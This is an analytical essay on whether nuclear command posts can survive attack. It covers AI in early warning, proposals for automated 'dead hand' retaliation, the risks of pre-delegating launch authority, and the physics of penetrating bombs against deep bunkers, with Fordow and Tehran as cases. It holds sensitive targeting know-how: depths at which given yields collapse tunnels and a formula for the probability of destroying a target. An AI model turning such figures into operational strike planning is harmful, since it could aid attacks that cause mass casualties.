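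| **Nuclear forces only** | Highest risk of deliberate use, by an attacker confident of crippling the network | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

These are hypotheses from network theory, and Schneider applies them mainly to the United States. She finds that American warning sensors are now numerous and varied enough for the system to keep working if several are lost, and that AI can help fill the gaps. But their data flows into a few large processing centres, where false data could mislead operators or make them distrust everything on their screens. She considers an attack using false data more likely and more dangerous than one that shuts a centre down.

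She also describes the command nodes as very vulnerable because they are scarce and poorly connected, though hard for a hacker to reach. Governments accept this fragility to prevent a rogue launch, which limits what duplication can achieve. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of one Starlink communications satellite at about $250,000, so spare links are becoming cheap. But a government can increase the number of people able to order a launch only by delegating that authority.

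### Whether AI would make leaders more careful

Schneider's article appeared in a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on new technology and nuclear stability. Another article in the roundtable, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), gives reasons why the risks of AI might make decision-makers more cautious. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, observes that many warnings about AI assume that governments will act against their own interests. Militaries want their systems to work and dislike giving up control over weapons of mass destruction, and leaders want to keep their options open as a war escalates. A warning algorithm would have to be trained on simulated nuclear attacks because there are hardly any real ones, and officers who know this have a good reason not to let it act alone.

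Horowitz also thinks AI could make early warning safer. A program that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think and perhaps catch a false alarm. But the shortage of real examples is a problem here too, because nobody could fully test how the program would behave in a real attack. An enemy might also hack it or feed it false signals.

The argument for caution depends on people judging the technology correctly, and Horowitz expects them to misjudge it at first. Early users tend to trust a new system too much. He cites the Patriot air defence crews who relied on a faulty identification and fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. Accidents may then make people trust the technology too little and ignore a program that could have exposed a false alarm. Their trust comes to match the technology's performance only as they gain experience with it.

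Horowitz concludes that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation, and that autocrats might prefer an algorithm to officers they distrust. He presents all this as theory because there is hardly any evidence yet. In their introduction to the roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe its contributors as collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term. They argue, as devil's advocates, that technology may come to favour defenders.

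Caution about algorithms also doesn't imply caution about launch authority. A government could keep software out of its nuclear weapons systems and still pre-delegate launch authority to a colonel. Ruling out an automatic system might even make it more likely to do so. Horowitz himself writes that fear of faster, AI-driven conventional war could encourage launch on warning and pre-delegation.

### Frightened leaders with safe command posts

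The main objection to the optimistic view is that leaders choose a launch posture based on whether they believe their command would survive, and they may be wrong. A government could delegate launch authority in panic even while its decoys were completely fooling the enemy. Several people who hold the optimistic view accept much of this objection. Winter-Levy lists delegating launch authority among the likely responses to fears about command, and Trinkunas and Lin think uncertainty about new technology itself gives states a reason to adopt riskier postures.

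Deception does little to relieve this fear, because a state cannot check whether the enemy knows which of its lorries are fake. It also has to wonder what the enemy is hiding. For this reason, Geist and Blumenthal predicted "a more jittery world", with more vigilance and more fatigue among forces at high readiness.

One reply is that the attacker is uncertain too. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. She doubts the president would simply believe this, or be sure enough to act on it. A leader who expects his enemy to have such doubts has less reason to believe an alarm. In the earlier crisis example, the leader with exposed command launched on evidence of 5,000 to 1. If he thinks doubt makes his enemy ten times less likely to attack, there is still about a one-in-six chance that the same alarm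 is false, so he waits. Schneider adds that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms, and a wargame with 580 players offers some evidence on the subject.

A worried government can also try to make itself less vulnerable before it changes its launch rules. Lin points out that it knows its own forces better than any attacker does, and can test its countermeasures in simulations. This should reassure a rich state more than a poor one. Uncertainty about whether a strike will work also restrains an attacker only if he recognizes it. If Horowitz is right that people trust new systems too much at first, an attacker may be most willing to strike when his AI is least reliable, and a frightened government would have good reason to suspect this.

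These replies also assume that states have time to adapt. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could allow a nuclear power to disarm a rival without suffering devastating retaliation. Winter-Levy agrees that there could be dangerous periods if AI improved faster than threatened states could respond, though he thinks military bureaucracies would slow the attacker too. Forecasts are little help in judging how much time states will have. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average respondent expected AI to need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but it was doing so within ten.

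Rivals would be able to see some advances, such as thousands of new radar satellites. But Winter-Levy notes that they might see no sign of better software for analysing data that a state already collects. A rival could miss a real breakthrough, or put its forces on hair-trigger alert over one that never happened.

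## The view that delegated or automatic retaliation prevents attacks on command

Some strategists think a threatened government can make itself safer by delegating or automating retaliation. They accept that command posts are vulnerable, but point out that an enemy would attack them mainly to stop the order to retaliate. If the weapons would launch anyway, killing the leader gains the enemy nothing, and may remove the one person who could end the war. The threatened leader also has less reason to launch on warning.

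Suppose an enemy thinks a surprise strike on the capital has a 60% chance of preventing retaliation. If it then hears of an arrangement to retaliate without the leader, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the arrangement exists and would work, its estimated chance of escaping retaliation falls to 30%. If it becomes 90% sure of the arrangement, that estimate falls to 6%. The arrangement can therefore deter an enemy who only half believes in it, but the state that adopts it runs the full risk of a mistaken launch whatever the enemy believes.

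### An American "dead hand"

The best-known American proposal of this kind is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy, low-flying cruise missiles might destroy command nodes ahead of a larger attack. They proposed that the president choose his responses in advance, and that an AI system then detect an attack, pick the approved option that fitted it and order the launch.

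Lowther and McGiffin weighed three alternatives and saw drawbacks in all of them. The United States could put its missiles on road and rail launchers so that they would survive a surprise attack, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could strike first on intelligence that an attack was imminent, which they called antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, leaving them equally short of time, in the hope of pushing everyone towards arms control. They were tentative about automation too. They wrote that AI had failed many times, and that a program can't learn nuclear war through repeated play, as it can learn the board game Go.

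Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, described how the system might work. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and show the president the response already chosen. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy that the system would respond to any strike. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they didn't.

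This proposal loses much of a dead hand's appeal. Lowther and McGiffin think the Soviet Perimeter system, built to allow retaliation after the leaders' deaths, gave Moscow the confidence to ride out a first strike. But their own automatic mode would respond to incoming weapons before any had landed, while the president might still be alive. It would launch on warning without a president to question the warning. The human referee is also a weak safeguard, because the system matters most when nobody may be left to settle a disagreement between algorithms.

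In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes that the threat has changed much. He notes that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more time. Submarines with cruise missiles have been able to threaten Washington for decades. This rebuts the claim that the danger is new, but Washington is still vulnerable.

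O'Brien would rather have mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and "letters of last resort" on missile submarines. British prime ministers write such letters to tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Such a letter can pre-delegate the decision to launch, depending on its instructions, so O'Brien objects more to automating retaliation than to allowing it after the president's death. The crew of a hidden submarine also has time to find out what has happened, which the automatic system would not allow.

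### Tying the leader's hands

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ask whether automation could make nuclear threats more believable in general. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can avoid the crash. An automated launch system could have a similar effect, since a program carries out its instructions however terrible the result. Delegating to officers commits a leader less firmly, because an officer still has to choose to fire.

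The argument applies well to decapitation strikes, because an enemy may doubt that retaliation would follow if the leader could be dead or his successors might see no point in it. Automation would address both doubts. Schwartz and Horowitz briefly mention that leaders without a secure second strike might find automation attractive for this purpose in theory.

Their main concern is aggression. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and automates a nuclear threat to keep NATO from intervening. Their surveys of British legislators and citizens provide some evidence that this could help Russia. A system built to protect a government that fears attack could therefore also help it seize territory, and its neighbours would have trouble telling which use it intended.

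Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, conclude that NATO countries should not build an automatic retaliation system. They warn that it could malfunction, or that hackers could use it to start a war or to disable retaliation. If it relied on machine learning, its operators might not understand how it reached its decisions, and might trust it too much anyway.

### Why an enemy might not believe it

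A dead hand can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but a government can easily announce one whether or not it exists. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that if automated threats work, leaders have a reason to bluff. The enemy can't check the software, because a government that shared its code might reveal a weakness. A demonstration or intelligence from the enemy's own spies could help convince the enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a government that was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his army. The United States, China, Britain and France, but not Russia, have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, which would presumably make such a claim harder for them to sustain.

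An enemy who doubts the system may attack despite it. A 30% chance of escaping retaliation is far too low to justify an attack in peacetime. But a government that thinks nuclear war is about to start anyway, as in Steinbruner's argument, will compare that chance with what it expects to happen if it waits. It may also attack the dead hand's own sensors and radio links.

The choice of trigger creates a more basic problem. If the system launches only after a nuclear explosion on home soil, an enemy can kill the leader with accurate conventional missiles without setting it off. If losing contact with the leader is enough, a nuclear war could start because of jamming, a power failure, or the accidental damage to shared communications that worries Press and Acton. The threat of retaliation can't deter an enemy from attacking nuclear command if it doesn't know it is doing so. The argument for a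 dead hand is therefore strongest for deterring a deliberate nuclear strike, and much weaker for deterring conventional strikes on leaders.

### Why a leader might refuse

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state eventually gives its forces the ability to launch, and that states differ in when they do it. Forces can have this ability without the authority to use it, as a submarine captain may have everything he needs to fire and still be under orders not to. If communications break down, a force that was given the ability early will "fail deadly", while one that doesn't yet have it will "fail safe". Some states fear that their forces would instead "fail impotent", unable to fire when the government most needed them to.

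The rulers with the strongest reason to delegate may be the least willing. Arceneaux finds that leaders who keep tight control until late in a crisis usually do so because they distrust their own military. A dictator with no trusted successor is an obvious target for decapitation but may fear his generals more than a foreign missile. Officers who can launch nuclear weapons would also be in a strong position in a coup.

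Automation may not fully solve this problem. A program has no ambitions, but people have to maintain it, and its trigger would have to distinguish a foreign attack from a domestic one. A crude system that launched whenever the ruler died could respond to a domestic assassination with a nuclear strike on a country that had nothing to do with it.

A leader can compromise by waiting until a crisis begins to delegate launch authority. Arceneaux thinks this has its own dangers, because control passes to the military just as information becomes less reliable and calming the crisis becomes more urgent.

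### The risk of a wrongful launch

Nobody knows how likely an officer with launch authority is to misuse it, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that 20 commanders can launch during a crisis, and that each has an independent 0.5% chance of doing so wrongly, through panic, misunderstanding or disobedience. The chance that all 20 behave correctly is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one wrongful launch is about 9.5%. Over seven such crises, that chance rises to just over 50%.

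Locks reduce the time during which a commander can make this mistake. If the leader withholds the codes for the first nine-tenths of the crisis, and the danger is spread evenly, each commander's chance falls to 0.05% and the total to about 1%. But the danger would probably be greatest near the end, when commanders would already have the codes. Withholding the codes also brings back the problem that a loyal officer can't fire if the leader is killed before releasing them.

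Narang notes that locks can delay but not prevent use by someone who has the weapon. They may also do little once a war has begun. A War on the Rocks article on American launch procedure explains that after a limited strike, the military could already hold the codes for selected further strikes and would not need the president to authenticate himself again.

If two officers make mistakes independently, a two-person rule cuts the total risk for 20 posts to about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, because both officers at the same post would have to make a mistake. But they probably share a bunker and a radio, and have heard the same frightening news. If the second officer goes along with the first officer's mistake one time in five, the total risk rises to about 2%.

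Errors can also be shared between posts. Suppose the only danger is a false report that has a 0.5% chance of occurring and would mislead all 20 commanders at once. The chance of any wrongful use would then be 0.5% instead of 9.5%, but all 20 would fire together. The average number of wrongful uses per crisis would still be 0.1. Governments might contain a war after one mistaken launch, but probably not after 20.

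| Arrangement for 20 launch posts | Chance of at least one wrongful use in a crisis |
|---|---|
| One commander at each, independent errors | 9.5% |
| Same, with codes withheld for nine-tenths of the crisis | 1.0% |
| Two people at each, independent errors | 0.05% |
| Two people at each, the second repeating one mistake in five | 2.0% |
| One commander at each, all misled by the same false report | 0.5%, but all 20 fire |

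Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, gives a reason to distrust all of these figures. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she argues that engineers can combine failure rates in this way only if the parts of a system fail randomly and independently, and that neither people nor software behave like that. The table shows which assumptions matter, but a government can't use it to judge how safe its own arrangements are.

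### Officers and machines

Pre-delegation and automation can both preserve the threat of retaliation after a leader's death, but they fail in different ways. An officer may panic, rebel, refuse to launch when he should or, as Arceneaux notes, fire because enemy troops are about to overrun his position. A machine would do none of these things, but it would lack the judgement that sometimes prevents a disaster. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack.

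A machine depends on its sensors and software, which can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. Leveson's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected that signal, but the software registered it as a landing and shut off the engines too early. In another example, a navy pilot on an exercise aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired what should have been a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software selected a better-placed missile, which was live. A spare computer running the same program would have selected the same missile. Leveson would keep AI out of nuclear command because engineers have no way to show that it is safe enough.

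Lowther and McGiffin would require several different algorithms to agree. That should prevent some false launches, but it also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack, so its designers would face the same always/never dilemma as everyone else in nuclear command. If three algorithms each independently recognised a real attack 95% of the time, all three would do so only about 86% of the time.

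They would also get much worse data in a war than in a laboratory. O'Brien points out that a program playing Go can always see where the pieces are. In a crisis, an enemy would feed the sensors false information, and once fighting began it would destroy some of them. A cautious program might then do nothing, while one that ignored the gaps in its data might launch by mistake.

Software can also repeat the misjudgements of the people who supply its data. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

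A government could combine delegated and automatic retaliation by having a machine unlock the weapons and leaving the launch to officers, much as in Perimeter. A wrongful launch would then require both the machine and the officers to be wrong. But when the weapons unlocked, the officers would know that the machine had registered their leaders as dead, and with communications down they might have little other information.

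## Can a deeply buried command post be destroyed?

A government that trusts its bunkers to survive an attack has less need to delegate launch authority or rush a launch. How far it can trust them depends mainly on their depth. Heavy conventional bombs can wreck a bunker near the surface, and a nuclear bomb that explodes just below ground can probably collapse a tunnel under 200 metres of granite. A few of the world's deepest sites could probably survive both. But an attacker may not need to destroy a command post, because one that can't send messages is no use to its government.

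### How rock protects a bunker

Most of the figures below come from *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a US National Research Council study that Congress requested while the Bush administration was seeking a new nuclear bunker-buster. The study reported that many underground command complexes and missile tunnels were between 100 and 400 metres deep, most of them less than 250 metres. A few were as deep as 500 or even 700 metres, in solid granite or limestone. These figures are two decades old, and several countries have kept digging since.

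A penetrating bomb is a narrow, heavy steel case whose momentum carries it into the ground before it explodes. It slows as it crushes the material in front of it and pushes it aside. The council calculated that one such weapon, at a fixed impact speed, would go 100 metres into silty clay, 30 metres into weak rock and 12 metres into rock of medium strength. A faster impact takes the bomb deeper only until the case bends or breaks. Real ground also has unmapped cracks, layers and boulders, which the council considered the greatest uncertainty in predicting how deep a bomb would get and whether it would survive.

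Once the bomb has stopped, its explosion has to damage the command post through the remaining rock. It crushes the rock around it and sends out a pressure wave, called ground shock. The wave weakens because it spreads over a growing area and loses energy cracking and squeezing the rock. Joints and layers in the rock reflect part of it. If the wave is still strong enough when it reaches a tunnel, it can squeeze the tunnel shut, or break slabs of rock off the wall and throw them inward.

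The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so doubling that distance takes eight times the energy. The largest American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, weighs about 13.6 tonnes, of which only about 2.4 tonnes is explosive. Scaling down the council's nuclear figures suggests that the bomb would collapse a tunnel within roughly ten metres of the explosion.

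A GBU-57 that stopped 12 metres down in rock could threaten a tunnel perhaps 20 or 25 metres below the surface. People often quote a penetration of about 60 metres for this bomb without giving the type of ground, which matters because it penetrates eight times as deep in clay as in rock. Even if it did go 60 metres into a mountain, it could threaten tunnels only down to about 70 metres.

### Why a nuclear bomb would explode underground

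A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. A nuclear weapon that explodes on the surface loses most of its energy to the air, because the fireball expands upward far more easily than into the ground. If it explodes under a few metres of rock, the rock confines the explosion long enough for much more of the energy to go into ground shock. The council estimated that a 300-kiloton weapon exploding three metres down would shake a deep tunnel about as hard as a 6-megaton weapon on the surface. Exploding underground therefore has about the same effect as multiplying the yield by 20, though the true factor could be from 15 to 25.

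Most of the benefit comes in those first three metres. A 300-kiloton weapon would have to penetrate about 15 metres for the gain to approach its limit of about 50 times. The extra depth would extend its reach by only about a third, because reach grows with the cube root of the gain. The bomb might also break on the way down.

The council also calculated how far below each explosion the shock in granite would still reach one kilobar, about a thousand times atmospheric pressure. It estimated that a shock of that strength would have about a 50 percent chance of collapsing an ordinary tunnel 10 to 20 metres wide.

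| Weapon | Depth at which the shock falls to one kilobar |
|---|---|
| 300 kilotons on the surface | 125 metres |
| 1 megaton on the surface | 186 metres |
| 5.6 megatons on the surface | 363 metres |
| 300 kilotons, three metres underground | 389 metres |

Ground shock fades quickly at these distances. For the buried 300-kiloton weapon, moving 29% further away, to 501 metres, cuts the stress from one kilobar to a quarter of a kilobar.

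An even chance of destruction isn't much use to an attacker who has to stop an order from getting out. For a high probability of destruction, the council put the limit at about 200 metres for a penetrating weapon of 300 kilotons and about 300 metres for one of a megaton. Those depths include most of the sites in its survey. By the same cube-root rule, destroying a bunker 700 metres down would take a penetrating weapon of nearly 13 megatons, about ten times the yield of the largest bomb in the American arsenal. This largely supports Lalwani's view that bunkers at this depth would survive a direct nuclear hit. But their survival is probable rather than certain, because an attacker who settled for an even chance against an ordinary tunnel would need only about 1.7 megatons.

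These figures rest on very few experiments. The United States exposed tunnels to damaging ground shock in eight underground nuclear tests, but designed only two of them, in 1962 and 1966, to test structures in granite. In those two tests, every structure in an excavation at least five metres wide collapsed. Some extremely hardened tunnels withstood three or four kilobars, but most failed at 1.5 or less. A government can therefore protect a command post better without digging deeper if it is willing to work in cramped rooms.

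The council also warned that estimates of the peak stress at a given depth are accurate only to within a factor of two. By its figures, a shock half as strong as predicted would shorten the reach of the 300-kiloton penetrator by about 70 metres.

All this assumes that the attacker knows the bunker's location and layout, and that the bomb reaches the target, penetrates the ground and explodes as intended. The National Research Council assumed a 100% chance of successful delivery in its calculations but said this was unrealistic.

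### What accuracy can and can't do

Press and Lieber argue that accurate weapons have largely defeated hardening. The standard formula for the chance that one weapon destroys its target shows why:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/E)²)

R is the lethal radius, the greatest distance by which the weapon can miss and still destroy the target. E is the aiming error, or "circular error probable", the distance of the aim point within which half of all shots land. The formula follows from assuming that shots scatter around the aim point in a bell curve, equally in every direction.

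If the lethal radius equals the aiming error, R/E is 1 and the chance of destroying the post is 50%. Halving the error raises R/E to 2 and the chance to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, the same as firing four independent weapons with the original accuracy. Doubling the lethal radius would have the same effect but is much harder, because it takes about eight times the yield.

Better accuracy greatly reduces the explosive yield needed to destroy a hard target on the surface, such as a missile silo. The council calculated that a 95% chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch takes about 70 kilotons if the aiming error is 100 metres, but less than one kiloton if the error is 10 metres. Command bunkers in basements are softer than silos, and the council put their hardness at generally under 30 pounds per square inch.

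Depth changes the calculation because part of the weapon's reach is used up in getting down to the target. Suppose that a weapon can wreck a tunnel up to 400 metres away in any direction, and that the tunnel is at depth d. By Pythagoras, the lethal radius measured along the surface is then √(400² − d²). At a depth of 390 metres it is only about 89 metres, and at 400 metres it is zero. The formula then gives these chances:

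| Depth of tunnel | Aiming error of 100 metres | Aiming error of 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | over 99% | over 99% |
| 390 metres | 42% | 89% |
| 410 metres | 0% | 0% |

Damage falls off gradually with distance from the explosion, so these numbers are oversimplified and overstate the attacker's chances at the shallower depths. The council's model gives a 300-kiloton penetrator a 95% chance of destroying a command post down to about 150 metres with an aiming error of 100 metres, and down to about 250 metres with an error of 10 metres. A tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore lets the attacker reach about 100 metres deeper with the same chance of success. That is enough to matter for many command posts, but even perfect aim would give no more than about an even chance at 400 metres.

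The argument that accuracy has defeated hardening is therefore right about silos and shallow bunkers, which are the great majority of hardened sites, but doubtful for the deepest ones. Accuracy still helps against deep sites, because an accurate bomb can hit a door or an air shaft, where there is far less rock to get through.

### Fallout from an attack on a bunker

An earth-penetrating nuclear weapon would not contain its own explosion. To trap the radioactive gases, a 300-kiloton weapon would have to explode at the bottom of a carefully sealed hole about 800 metres deep, and no bomb can penetrate more than a small fraction of that distance. If it exploded three metres underground, it would throw radioactive rock and soil into the air and kill about as many people as it would on the surface. Penetration reduces deaths only because it allows a smaller bomb to destroy the same target.

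For a target in or near a dense city, the council estimated thousands to more than a million casualties, depending mainly on the yield. In remote areas, the estimates ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, and the wind alone could change the number of fallout deaths by a factor of more than 100. About half of the strategically important buried sites were in or near cities. No nuclear weapon can kill a government in a bunker under its capital without killing other people too.

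Nuclear penetrators with yields below five kilotons are too weak to destroy hardened, deeply buried targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* described the idea that they could as one of the "urban myths" in the American debate. By the cube-root rule, a five-kiloton weapon would reliably reach a tunnel only about 50 metres down.

### Fordow and Isfahan

Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, under what analysts usually estimate to be 80 to 90 metres of rock. That is deeper than the GBU-57 can penetrate, even on the optimistic figures above. American B-2 bombers still dropped twelve GBU-57s on the plant on 22 June 2025.

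The planners targeted ventilation shafts instead of relying on the bombs to get through the mountain. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a Pentagon briefing that the crews had aimed six bombs at each of two shafts. The first bomb in each group was to knock off a concrete cap, the next four were to fall down the open shaft and explode in the plant, and the sixth was a spare. The attack was designed around the weak points of one site, which Caine said specialists had been studying for about fifteen years.

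The effect of the US strikes on Iran's nuclear programme became a political dispute within days. An early report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a setback of only a few months (Fortune, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists the views that followed: unnamed officials told CNN that Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges were largely intact, President Trump insisted that the programme had been "obliterated", the director of national intelligence said it would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon settled on a setback of one to two years.

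Some of this disagreement comes from judging the whole programme rather than the plant, since a programme can recover quickly from losing a plant if it has saved its uranium and has machines elsewhere. There is more agreement about the plant itself. Murphy, in *IAEA chief expects ‘very significant damage’ at Iran’s Fordow site*, reported for Reuters that Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear watchdog, expected very significant damage underground but thought nobody could yet tell its extent. Days later, according to the Latin Times, Grossi told French radio that the centrifuges were no longer operational, because such precise machines could not have withstood the vibration. Five months after the war, the Institute for Science and International Security, a private Washington group that studies satellite images, judged that Fordow and the two other main nuclear sites had been largely destroyed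 and had seen little significant activity since.

The bombs probably put Fordow out of action, whether or not any burst inside the hall. They might not have disabled a command post at the same depth. Shaking that ruins a centrifuge might only knock a radio off its shelf. Command posts also don't need large halls, and their builders can mount equipment on springs or line tunnels with material that crushes and absorbs the shock.

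The dispute over the damage may be the more important lesson for decapitation. The United States controlled the sky over Fordow and had excellent satellites, but its agencies couldn't agree on what had happened underground. An attacker who bombs a nuclear command post has to know within minutes whether anyone inside can still give an order, and otherwise has to assume that someone can.

The United States did not use the GBU-57 at Isfahan, where Iran kept enriched uranium in deep tunnels. CNN reported that Caine had told senators in a closed briefing that the tunnels were so deep that the bombs would probably be ineffective. It fired cruise missiles instead. According to The Media Line's *IAEA Says Iran’s Fordo Site Likely Suffered Major Damage*, Grossi said that the missiles hit buildings above ground and appeared to damage tunnel entrances. The decision not to use the GBU-57 is stronger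 evidence than most of the claims about Fordow, because the military had strong reason to want the site destroyed and its planners judged that their best conventional weapon probably could not destroy it.

### The bunker under Tehran

The closest thing to a test against a command post came on 6 March 2026, a week into the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. About 50 Israeli aircraft dropped more than 100 munitions on a bunker beneath the leadership compound in the middle of Tehran. Arab News' *Israel destroys Khamenei’s bunker in Tehran now being used as shelter* (2026) describes the bunker as a complex spread over several city blocks.

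Israel's military said the bunker was an emergency post from which Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would have run the war. Israel killed him above ground in its opening strike, before he could get there. Other senior officials kept using the compound, according to an Israeli statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Khamenei’s secret bunker under Tehran destroyed by Israeli military jet bombardment*. Annahar's *Israel says it destroyed Khamenei’s underground bunker in Tehran airstrike* reported an Israeli media estimate that some leaders were inside when the bombs fell.

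Israel said that it had destroyed the bunker and published footage of the attack. The footage of bombs landing can't confirm the damage underground, and Fordow is a reason to be careful with an attacker's first account. Still, the claim is plausible, because central Tehran stands mostly on gravel, sand and clay, which bombs penetrate far more easily than granite, and Israel could keep hitting the same spot now that it had little to fear from Iranian air defences. Because there is no reliable figure for the bunker's depth, the strike is weak evidence of whether a site under a mountain could be destroyed.

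The Israeli strike on Khamenei's bunker in Tehran gives an idea of the effort involved. Israel used 50 aircraft against one complex, with an average of at least two munitions each. According to The Times of Israel's *Israeli Air Force destroys Khamenei's underground bunker in Tehran* (2026), two Israeli intelligence units had spent years mapping the site. A disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would require hitting dozens of command posts at the same moment, and an attacker could hardly repeat this effort on that scale. Such an attack is easier to imagine against a poor state with two or three bunkers under its capital.

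### Burying a site and cutting it off

At most of Iran's underground missile bases, the United States and Israel bombed tunnel entrances, roads and launchers caught outside rather than trying to break through the rock. Analysts quoted in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which To Vima republished, said this was because Iran had many such sites and the United States had a limited supply of bombs that could get below the surface.

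CNN later examined satellite images of 18 of these bases. Its analysis, which GDN Online reprinted, found that by late May 2026 Iran had used bulldozers and dump trucks to reopen 50 of the 69 tunnel entrances the strikes had hit. Iran had also filled almost all the craters in the roads. Experts told CNN that about 1,000 missiles were still in the tunnels and that the stockpile had probably taken little damage.

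Crews began digging well before the April ceasefire. They worked at great risk, and American and Israeli aircraft often hit their excavators. Nicole Grajewski, an assistant professor at Sciences Po, told The Irish Times (2026) that Iran would fire from a base that had been under persistent attack, which she said "we only discovered" late in the war. She thought quick excavation, repaired launchers or decoys could explain it.

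Strikes buried the entrance to the base at Dezful in June 2025 and March 2026, and within months the Iranians were digging it out again, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026). In October, Ellis-Jones's *Construction Of Iran's "Eagle 44" Underground Airbase Hasn't Stopped Despite War* (2026) described new construction and cleared wreckage at another bombed site, an airbase with underground hangars.

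CNN found that Iran fired at vastly reduced rates while its tunnel entrances were under attack, so sealing them achieved a large part of what the attackers needed during those weeks. Blocked tunnels can also help the defender, because earth in a tunnel mouth helps keep out blast. Fortune reported that satellites photographed trucks and bulldozers at Fordow from 19 June 2025, and that later images showed the tunnel entrances had been sealed with dirt before the American bombs arrived.

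Rubble blocking the doors stops a missile base from working because large vehicles have to get out, but a command post only has to send a short message. Its staff could be trapped behind a collapsed entrance with weeks of food and air and still order a launch. To stop that order from getting out, an attacker has to hit the post's antennas, cables and relay stations, along with its power supply if there is no generator inside.

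Those links are much softer than the bunker, because an antenna has to be at or near the surface to be of much use. The council noted that it may be possible to stop a facility from functioning, or the network it belongs to, without destroying the facility itself. Israel tried something similar against the buried centrifuge hall at Natanz in June 2025. Its bombs did not appear to pierce the hall, but its aircraft also hit the power supply and other support buildings, according to WBHM's *Obliterated?*

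The defender can respond by adding more communication links. If a bunker has four independent links and an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each one, the attack has about a 66% chance of stopping the bunker from sending orders. With eight links, the chance falls to 43%. Another antenna a few kilometres away costs far less than another hundred metres of tunnel, though it also gives the enemy another target to find.

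How long the bunker must be out of contact depends on what the attacker wants. If he wants to destroy missiles in their silos before they can launch, the few minutes' delay that Press had in mind could be enough, and the time it takes to dig out a door doesn't matter. If someone can restore contact, losing it for a day would do less harm to a state that only wants to retaliate from its submarines than to one that relies on limited nuclear use to stop an invasion.

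### New weapons for deep targets

The American government evidently thinks its conventional bombs are not enough, but its nuclear options are also limited. The B61-11 is the only bomb in its nuclear arsenal designed specifically to penetrate the ground before exploding. *New Nuclear Bunker Buster Bomb Plans Revealed*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, gives reported yields of between 340 and 400 kilotons and a stockpile of fewer than 100. Kosvinsky Kamen, a Russian nuclear command bunker under a mountain in the northern Urals, is thought to have been a major reason for the B61-11's development. The older B83-1 has a yield in the megaton range but no special ability to penetrate the ground.

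The United States completed the first production unit of the B61-13 in May 2025. The bomb adds a guidance kit to a warhead of about the B61-7's yield, usually put at 340 to 360 kilotons. The government describes it as an option against some "harder and large-area military targets". Its accuracy should make it very effective against shallow bunkers, but it should be much less effective against a site like Kosvinsky because it lacks the B61-11's ability to penetrate deep into the ground. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists $49.4 million for the B61-13 in fiscal year 2026 and a request for $46.4 million in 2027.

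The United States is also developing a successor to the B61-11, called the Nuclear Deterrent System-Air-delivered. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype*, traces the requirement to the 2022 review of American nuclear policy. Congress gave the Air Force $39 million for its part of the work in fiscal 2025 and $57 million in 2026, which pays for prototype parts and ground tests. The Air Force initially plans to carry the weapon on the B-2 bomber and the F-15E, a fighter it could base much closer to the target.

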